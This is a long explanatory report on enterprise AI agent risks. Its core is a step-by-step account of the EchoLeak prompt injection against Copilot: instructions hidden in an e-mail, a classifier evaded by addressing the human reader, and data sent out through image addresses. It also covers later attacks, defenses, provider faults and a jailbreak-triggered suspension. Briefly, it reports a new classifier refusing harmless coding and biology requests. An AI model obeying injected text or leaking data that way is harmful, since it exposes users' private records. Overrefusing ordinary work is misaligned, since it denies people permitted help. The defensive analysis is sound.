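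## How EchoLeak took data out through an assistant's own access

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's e-mail and files. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker could use it to steal text by sending one e-mail to an employee, without access to the company's network and without the employee clicking on anything. By comparison, an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic usually learns only the topic of a conversation.

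EchoLeak relied on prompt injection, with the instructions hidden in that e-mail. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. EchoLeak needed no jailbreak because looking up facts and adding an image to an answer are ordinary tasks for an assistant.

### From an e-mail to the attacker's server

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and puts the relevant passages into the context of the model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. Outsiders can send e-mail to a mailbox that Copilot searches, even though they cannot ask Copilot anything themselves.

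Itay Ravia, who heads the Aim team that found the flaw, explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Copilot first had to retrieve the e-mail, so Aim wrote a long message with sections on many common workplace topics and put the same instructions in each. Copilot would then retrieve some part of the message when asked about various subjects.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia notes that there are few good collections of real injections for training such classifiers, and that injections can take almost any wording, tone or language.

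The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter missed some ways of formatting them. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser would request the image and send the stolen text as part of the address.

The Copilot page accepted images only from a list of approved domains, most of them Microsoft's. One of these hosted a Teams service that fetched any address it received. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft's service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The e-mail also contained an instruction that the model not cite it as a source. A clerk who asked Copilot about the Harlow invoice could have received a correct answer with a broken image in it, while the attacker received Harlow's bank details.

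Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim published its findings on June 11. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

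In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack the first real-world exploit of its kind, but the only known uses were Aim's own demonstrations. Simon Willison saw it as an extended version of a data-theft attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products (Willison, 2025, a blog entry with the same title as Ravia's report). Aim's main advance was that the victim no longer had to click a link or point the assistant at a malicious document.

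Customers could do little about EchoLeak. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it, and Microsoft knew of the flaw for about four months before customers did. But Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

### Three conditions for theft

Such theft is possible when a system has access to private data, reads material that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Copilot met all three conditions, and the invoice agent would too if it could e-mail customers.

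This kind of theft requires private data, an agent that reads text from outsiders, and a way for data to leave. Removing any one of the three blocks it. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If the agent reads only text that trusted staff wrote, an outsider cannot give it instructions. If no data can leave, the attacker receives nothing, even though the model may still follow the attacker's instructions.

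The invoice agent needs the customer record and Harlow's e-mails to do its job, so the third condition is the easiest to remove. Once the agent has read text written by anyone outside the firm, the firm's software could block every message or web request to an outside address unless the clerk approves it.

Suppose one of Harlow's e-mails contains a hidden instruction to send other customers' discounts to an outside address. The agent reads this e-mail in request 5, and the software marks the session as containing outside text. In request 9 the agent reads the sales e-mail that mentions another customer's discount, and the model follows the hidden instruction and proposes an e-mail that includes the discount. The software blocks the e-mail because the session is marked and the address is outside. The agent can still read the internal e-mail in request 10 and tell the clerk about Harlow's 5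 percent.

The firm has to enforce the rule in ordinary code, because a model that has accepted the attacker's instruction may ignore a written policy. The code must also display the agent's answer without images or clickable links, or the data could leave through the clerk's browser, as in EchoLeak. The mark has to depend on who wrote the text, so that Harlow's e-mail is still marked as Harlow's when a sales manager inside the firm forwards it.

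The rule reduces automation, because the agent can no longer reply to Harlow by itself. A clerk who has to approve fifty replies a day may stop reading them. The firm could instead let the agent send replies without approval, but only to the address in the customer record. A stranger could then not choose where the reply goes, but Harlow could still plant an instruction and receive another customer's discount in the reply. To prevent that, the firm would also have to limit the agent to Harlow's own records.

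Blocking outgoing data prevents data theft but not other damage. An injected instruction could still make the agent tell the clerk that the firm had agreed to a 10 percent discount, or issue a credit note if it has permission. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The agent's permission to change records therefore needs separate limits.

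### Why a local model would have leaked too

EchoLeak did not depend on where the model ran. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines would have produced the same image address if it had followed the e-mail's instructions. Ravia warns that any application built on a language model may be vulnerable to similar attacks if it accepts untrusted input.

Cutting a self-hosted model's server off from the internet would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee's browser made the request. A self-hosting firm has to restrict every part of the system that can contact the outside, including the page that displays the answers and the tools the agent calls. It also has to check what the approved destinations do, because a firewall that allowed Teams traffic would have let EchoLeak's request through.

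With restrictions on outgoing connections, self-hosting does help, because the firm can run the whole assistant on a network with no outside connections. A firm that uses a closed API can apply the same restrictions, except on its connection to the provider. The provider still receives the context, but an attacker who sent an e-mail does not. A firm that wants to keep the context from both therefore needs to self-host as well as restrict outgoing connections.

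### SearchLeak and other attacks of 2026

Microsoft had to fix another flaw in Copilot a year later. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that a crafted link on a genuine microsoft.com address could make Copilot's enterprise search leak e-mails, calendar entries and indexed files. The Next Web reports that the attack, called SearchLeak, combined three bugs and needed one click. Filters for suspicious web addresses were unlikely to flag the link because it led to Microsoft. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on June 4, 2026, rated it critical, and has since fixed it fully, again without any action by customers.

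Other companies' agents have had similar problems. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *AI agent security*. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and the memory that agents keep between sessions. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

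### How often injections succeed

Providers train their models to resist injected instructions, with considerable success. In August 2026, OpenAI published test results for Sol, Terra and Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol about 0.05 percent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks arriving through tools and outside content, as in EchoLeak, succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Both companies have since released newer models.

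A 3 percent success rate is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can easily send many e-mails. An attacker who sent 100 messages of the kind OpenAI tested could expect about three to work, and may need only one.

Repeating an attack raises its chance of success by less than it would if each try were independent, however. VentureBeat reported on tests that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an earlier Claude model. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first try and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 tries. Independent tries would have reached 79 percent by the eighth. Some attacks evidently kept failing no matter how often the testers repeated them. With safeguards on, the success rate within 200 tries was still 57.1 percent.

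Attack success rates also depend heavily on the test. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and banking tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions. The most effective group of attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time, while OpenAI's figure for the same model was 2.94 percent. These results are compatible because the first covers only the most effective group and OpenAI used a different test. A firm should expect attackers to look for the most effective group too. Attacks also succeeded 48 percent of the time against an undefended Qwen model that the researchers ran on their own machines, so hosting the model did not solve the problem either.

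OpenAI does not expect training to prevent every prompt injection attack. In December 2025, after researchers manipulated its Atlas browser with a few words hidden in a document, the company wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

### Defenses that do not rely on the model

The simplest defense is to label outside text and tell the model not to obey it. Reddy and Gujral recommend this as one measure among several. It can help, but it depends on the model following that instruction. In one of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, using delimiters to separate pieces of text cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna from 97.5 to 35 percent. In another, the "sandwich" defense, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, coincided with a rise in attack success from 50.5 to 73.1 percent.

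Stronger designs leave the decision to ordinary software. CaMeL, one of the best known, uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan for the whole task. The second reads outside text and extracts values from it but cannot call tools. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in Harlow's e-mail could give the program a false discount, but it could not add a step that sends data to a stranger.

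A fixed plan works poorly when each step depends on what the previous one found. The invoice agent checked the warehouse record only because the e-mails mentioned a late delivery. A planner that had seen only the clerk's eight-word request might not have included that check.

PACE, Li and colleagues' own design, lets the model choose its steps freely and checks each tool call just before it runs. One check traces the data for a path from protected or untrusted information to a risky action. The other compares the action with what the user's request authorized. The clerk's question about why Harlow had underpaid justifies reading invoices and e-mails but not writing to a stranger, so the software would refuse to send the message even if the model proposed it.

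The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn. The attack figures are for the most successful group of attacks on each benchmark.

| Defense | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: task success | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.8% | 19.5% | 74.8% |
| CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% | 0% | 73.6% |

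On AgentDyn, CaMeL blocked every attack but also failed every task. On AgentDojo, it lowered task success by about 17 points and still let through more than a third of the worst attacks.

Li and colleagues ran the competing defenses themselves, and the designers of those systems might have configured them better. On a web-browsing benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 23.8 percent of the time with FIDES, another design that tracks data flows, but only 4.8 percent of the time with no defense. This suggests that FIDES was a poor fit for the test setup, because tracking data should not make an agent easier to hijack.

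PACE may also lower task success more than the table suggests. The researchers report a drop of at most three points on the full benchmarks. But when they compared versions of PACE on a smaller set of cases, using the Qwen model, the complete system cut task success on AgentDyn from 66.7 to 33.3 percent.

In the same comparison, the data-flow check alone stopped every attack on the AgentDojo cases but reduced task success from 76.8 to 13.6 percent. The authorization check alone also stopped every attack, with task success at 64.6 percent. An agent that reads outside text and then acts often creates data paths that look suspicious, but most of them are a legitimate part of its task. Information about the user's request helps the software distinguish more of these legitimate paths from attacks.

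Attackers adapt to defenses, so Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for new attacks on 30 AgentDojo targets, each an action the user had not authorized. The search succeeded on 21 targets without a defense and on none with PACE. With only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11 percent. An attacker could also search for longer than the study's limit of 50 runs per target.

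PACE can also miss data the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces, and it covers only the effects that developers have declared for each tool. It treats the agent's final answer as a possible exit for data. But if developers had not declared that displaying an answer can make a browser load an image, PACE would not check the image's address. Before EchoLeak, a developer could easily have overlooked a Teams service that fetches web pages on request.

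## Degraded answers and a withdrawn model at Anthropic

A tool-using agent can also fail without an attacker if its provider makes a mistake or loses permission to offer the model. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company explained why. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 19 days.

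### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the bad answers of 2025 to three separate faults in the systems that ran the models.

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own API | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Improbable tokens in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
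| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 26 to September 12 | Not published |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for contexts of up to a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines made the misrouting far more common, and the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked two days later.

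The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If each of the invoice agent's ten requests had an independent 16 percent chance of being misrouted, about 83 percent of investigations would include at least one misrouted request. With sticky routing, fewer investigations would be affected, but nearly every step of those could be degraded.

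The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who wrote in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how the next token is chosen. The software has to find the most probable candidates, and it spreads this work over many chips. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the top token sometimes vanished from the list. Anthropic worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. This exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the top candidates. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only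 for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. The bug could also come and go depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Customers who bought Claude from a cloud company were affected much less. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google Cloud, and the other two faults did not occur on either platform.

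### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic's incident report for customers, *Model output quality* (2025), begins on September 9, five weeks after the first fault appeared. It described two faults and listed both as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3. The postmortem of September 17 described three faults.

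Before deploying a change to everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small group. These checks didn't pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which a benchmark that scores only the final answer will miss. The company also admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

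Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. Firms worried about data exposure want these limits. A firm with zero data retention leaves the provider no stored conversations to examine, so it has to collect its own evidence. It could, for example, rerun a failed invoice investigation with invented names and amounts and send Anthropic the result.

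Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers cannot check this directly, but the published details, such as Thai words appearing in answers, fit a series of engineering mistakes better than a plan to save money.

### Later reports about coding agents

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent Codex that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report, attributed the complaints to a combination of gradual shifts in behavior and smaller problems. The team found no single large fault.

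OpenAI's investigation of Codex seems to have missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, traced a fault to a security change that OpenAI had shipped on October 1, a month before the team's report. On January 8, 2026, he sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce the fault, and measurements, and a fix followed the next day. He could trace the fault because it was in the part of Codex that runs on the user's computer, and the code for that part is public. No customer could have examined Anthropic's servers this way.

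In spring 2026 Anthropic received more complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes. On March 4 the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code respond faster. On March 26 it introduced a bug that, in any session left idle for over an hour, deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions. On April 16 it told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from this instruction, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, scores on one of them fell by 3 percent.

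Anthropic reversed the last of these changes on April 20. The changes could affect firms that had built their agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a ready-made agent loop, but not firms that had written their own loop, because the API itself was not affected.

### What a customer can test

The simplest check is to keep a set of past cases with known answers and run the agent on them regularly. This can detect a large change but not a small or occasional one. Suppose a firm runs 50 cases a day and each has a 90 percent chance of passing. On most days, chance alone will move the score by up to about 8 points in either direction. Misrouting at its initial rate of 0.8 percent would have lowered the pass rate on single-request tests from 90 to 89.3 percent, even if every misrouted request had failed. Detecting a drop that small would take more daily cases than a firm could afford to run.

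Checks on live traffic are cheaper and cover every request. The firm's own code can reject a tool call with an invalid argument or an answer in an unexpected alphabet. Such checks would have caught the second fault of 2025 the first time it affected one of the firm's requests. They do not catch answers that are well formed but wrong.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", which run a firm's tests on a new model version and block it until the results meet set standards. A gate works well when the provider offers the new version under a new name. It cannot block a change the provider makes to its servers under the old name, because the change is already live when the firm first tests it.

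Statistical tests can detect some of these changes. The question became prominent in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4's behavior at different dates, though OpenAI had openly labeled those versions as different. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) put the problem in its current form in *Model Equality Testing*. A customer samples answers from a trusted copy of a model and from the API, then tests whether both samples could come from the same probability distribution. They applied this test to nine companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models.

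### An hourly audit of 189 endpoints

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method. Along with each chosen token, some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, but their averages stay steady as long as the model and the system running it do not change.

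The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and asked for one token back. For each endpoint they compared the averages from one set of 24 readings with those from the next:

*S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|*

Here *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two sets, and *n* is the number of different tokens. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less probable. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year. The two older methods they compared it with would cost $146 and $332.

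They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

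The absence of observed changes at OpenAI is unlikely to be luck. If its endpoints had changed at the average rate for all providers, the expected number of changes would have been about six, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.3 percent.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A firm that chooses an open-weight model for stability gains little if it rents the model through another company's API. The host can change the numerical precision, the software or the model itself, and the firm cannot tell from the downloadable weights which weights the host is running.

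None of the 37 changes has a confirmed cause, and some may have been harmless updates. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also requires the API to return log probabilities, which 23 percent of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. Anthropic was not among the ten providers. If it had been, 24 readings a day would have hit a fault affecting 0.8 percent of requests about once every five days, which would barely have moved the averages.

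A follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detects model changes using only the text of the answers. The researchers searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to zero, tiny numerical differences decide between the two, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of them. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

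A dishonest provider could avoid a sudden change by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in API fees, the test detected a simulated 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 real endpoints presumed honest. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. The researchers created the substitutions, so the results do not show that any provider cheats.

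Calculating the test's scores requires the advertised model's weights, so a customer can use it on a hosted open-weight model but not on Claude or GPT. Customers of closed models largely have to trust the provider. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one the company used in its published safety tests. Six of the nine also had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

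### The export-control order of June 12, 2026

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

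The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An API key identifies a company's account, but a request could come from any of that company's employees or customers. An agent that starts work on a schedule may have no user. Anthropic therefore turned off both models for everyone, although the directive did not tell it to cut off Americans. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

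The government cited national security, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

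Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to keep this capability from foreigners. But the test covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, and officials may have worried about what else the same method could unlock. Anthropic said nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked Fable's hacking abilities in general.

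### What customers lost

On June 14 more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities before attackers could, and that the restriction left them less time to do so.

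Asian and European businesses could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening they lost access to Fable, so McCann's (2026) claim in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that they were locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days "with no recourse" is too strong. Few firms can have built anything important on Fable, since it had been on sale for only three days. An order against a model that firms had used for a year would have done much more damage, and the government could have issued it with just as little notice.

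Switching models could still take work. Greenberg Traurig advised firms to find every tool that might call the suspended models, including through aliases and automatic fallbacks, and to check whether their customer commitments, data rules and validation procedures allowed the replacement. A bank that has validated an agent on one model may have to repeat much of the validation for another.

The executives asked for the models back and did not threaten to leave. This is weak support for Xu and colleagues' view that such risks hold back adoption. It suggests that firms wanted the strongest available model enough to risk losing it again.

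### The terms of the return

The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, and later through the cloud companies.

Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. An agent that uses Fable may therefore get some of its steps from a different model. In July, Fable 5 refused requests that it had answered in June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

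Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale might make future orders more predictable, but it would not limit the government's power to issue them.

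Other providers face this risk too. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That request delayed a release, which disrupts customers much less than losing a model they already use.

### The Pentagon and its contractors

Some firms had already lost access to Claude because of an earlier dispute. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. A contractor whose agent was built on Claude had to switch to another model, even though the service was working normally.

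Hosting a model would not protect a contractor from this kind of decision, because a customer as powerful as the Pentagon can forbid its suppliers from using any model, whether downloaded or closed.

### Forty calls in a row

Ordinary errors are far more common than government orders, and the chance of hitting one grows with each call an agent makes. If each call succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, a run of *n* calls succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. If the software retries each failed call once, the probability rises to *(1 − (1 − p)²)ⁿ*. The table applies both formulas to a run of 40 calls.

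| Success rate per call | Run succeeds without retries | Run succeeds with one retry per call |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | More than 99.99% |
| 99% | 67% | 99.6% |
| 70% | Almost never | 2% |

Retries almost eliminate the effect of brief, independent errors. They fail when the errors have a common cause, because the second attempt hits the same problem as the first. In November 2025, for example, Codex had raised error rates for about four hours (OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025)). A program that retries for a minute or two would have given up long before the errors stopped. An incident in January 2026 lasted 34 minutes (OpenAI's *Codex Github Issues* (2026)). An agent with no deadline could have waited for it to end.

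A provider's average success rate is a poor predictor of how many runs will fail. If 1 percent of calls fail at random, a third of 40-call runs fail without retries. If the failed calls all fall within one outage of about seven hours a month, only the runs that overlap with it fail, but retries cannot prevent those failures.

A firm can save those runs by storing the agent's history on its own systems and resuming from the failed call rather than restarting from the beginning. A restarted agent might repeat an action, such as issuing Harlow a credit note. If the firm has let the provider store the history to avoid resending it, the firm may be unable to retrieve it until the outage ends.

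Retries don't help when the model itself has become worse. A misrouted request in August 2025 returned an answer without an error message, so nothing triggered a retry in the firm's software. Because of the sticky routing, a retry would probably have gone to the same server.

### Fixed versions, second providers and downloaded weights

| Remedy | Outage at the provider | Faults like those of 2025 | Order like that of June 2026 |
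|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | No help | No help | No help |
| Same model through a cloud company | Probably helps | Would have avoided most of them | No help |
| Older model from the same provider | Helps only if the outage spares it | Helps only if the fault spares it | Worked |
| Second provider | Helps | Helps once the firm notices | Helps unless the order covers both |
| Downloaded weights | Firm handles its own outages | Firm controls updates but handles its own faults | Firm keeps its copy |

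All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study offer version names that include a date or number, and five document a way to fix an application to one exact version. This prevents the common problem of a model changing unexpectedly under the same name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases, so an agent that used that name got a different model each time. Fixing the version keeps the weights the same, but the servers, routing and safety classifiers around them can still change.

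Fixed model versions also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. The AI company Cohere retired one of its models 11 months before Bedrock did. A firm can sometimes gain time by buying the same model from another provider, but eventually it has to move its agent to a new version and retest it on a schedule the provider sets.

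A second provider covers more kinds of failure. If each of two providers were unavailable 0.5 percent of the time and their outages were independent, both would be down together for about a minute a month. The outages are not fully independent, because the providers may share cloud companies and are subject to the same government. On June 11, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shutdown, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had elevated error rates in Codex (Pingoru's *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex* (2026)). If that incident had come a day later, some firms' backup would have been failing when they switched to it.

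Using a second provider increases the firm's data exposure, because another company, with its own retention rules and staff, receives the firm's documents. The firm also has to adapt its instructions and tool descriptions to the second model and keep testing both models. A backup that nobody has tried for six months may not work when the firm needs it. Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, told McCann that firms should write a second model into their contracts, because a frontier model "can now go dark on a government's word".

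Downloaded weights offer the strongest protection against withdrawal and silent change. No provider can recall a file that the firm already has, and the firm can confirm that the file is unchanged with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. A government could forbid the firm to use the model but could not switch it off remotely. The software that runs the weights can still contain bugs like Anthropic's, but the firm decides when to update that software, and its engineers can read every failed conversation because the firm owns the data.

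In return, the firm has to keep its own machines running. A single server that works 99 percent of the time is down for about seven hours a month. A second, equally reliable server would cut this to about four minutes if the two failed independently, but each would need enough capacity to carry the whole load, so half of the expensive hardware would normally be spare. A power cut or a bad software update could still stop both, and someone has to be on call to repair them.

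A firm can run its agent on a closed model and keep a downloaded model ready for tasks that cannot wait. The clerk's question about Harlow could wait four hours for an outage to end, but perhaps not 19 days.

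## The ToolBench test of open models against a closed API

A downloaded model can replace a closed API, or stand in for one during an outage, only if it can do the agent's work. In May 2023, open models mostly could not. Xu and colleagues combined the claim about industrial adoption with an experiment on how to make open models better at using tools.

The claim is much less well supported than the experimental results. The paper's only evidence for it is news reports of the Samsung and JPMorgan restrictions, and the experiment does not measure data exposure, uptime or resistance to attack. The researchers assumed that firms wanted open models and tested only whether developers could make them good enough.

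The researchers' employer, SambaNova, had an interest in the result. It sells systems for running open models, and it wrote in a post about the work that it strives to enable open-source models on its platform. The researchers ran one of the models in the study on SambaNova's chips. These ties are a reason to check their summary against their tables, although they did publish the scores least favorable to them.

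The ToolBench benchmark described here is unrelated to the training dataset of the same name in *ToolLLM*, a paper on more than 16,000 real-world APIs. The ToolLLM researchers generated that dataset automatically with ChatGPT.

### Three ways to get a tool call wrong

The SambaNova benchmark has eight tasks, including looking up the weather, searching for homes, booking trips, editing Google Sheets and shopping in a simulated online store called WebShop. In each test, the model gets a goal in ordinary language and a description of the available functions, and must write the function calls that achieve the goal.

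Xu and colleagues sorted the open models' failures into three kinds and chose a remedy for each. In the examples below, the invoice agent is looking up Harlow's payments.

| Error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | The model calls the function for invoices instead of the one for payments | Tune the model on examples of each tool in use |
| Wrong arguments | The model enters "Harlow Ltd" where the function expects a customer number | Show the model similar solved examples in the prompt |
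| Text that cannot run | The model writes "Sure, here is how to find the payments" | Add a system prompt, a standing instruction to write only code |

For the tuning, a developer writes templates that pair a request, such as one for homes in a certain city below a certain price, with the correct function calls. A program then fills in many cities and prices, so a few templates produce many training examples. For the second remedy, the developer solves some sample requests by hand. When a new request arrives, software adds the most similar samples to the prompt.

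The researchers estimated that each tool requires about one developer day. A firm whose agent uses 30 tools would need about six working weeks of one developer's time, and would have to redo some of the work whenever a tool changed.

### Parity in four tasks out of eight

On Home Search, the remedies raised the success rate of Meta's LLaMA-30B from 0 to 87.0 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76.6 percent without them and 98.0 percent with example retrieval and the system prompt. The remaining remedy, tuning, was unavailable for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not let customers tune it.

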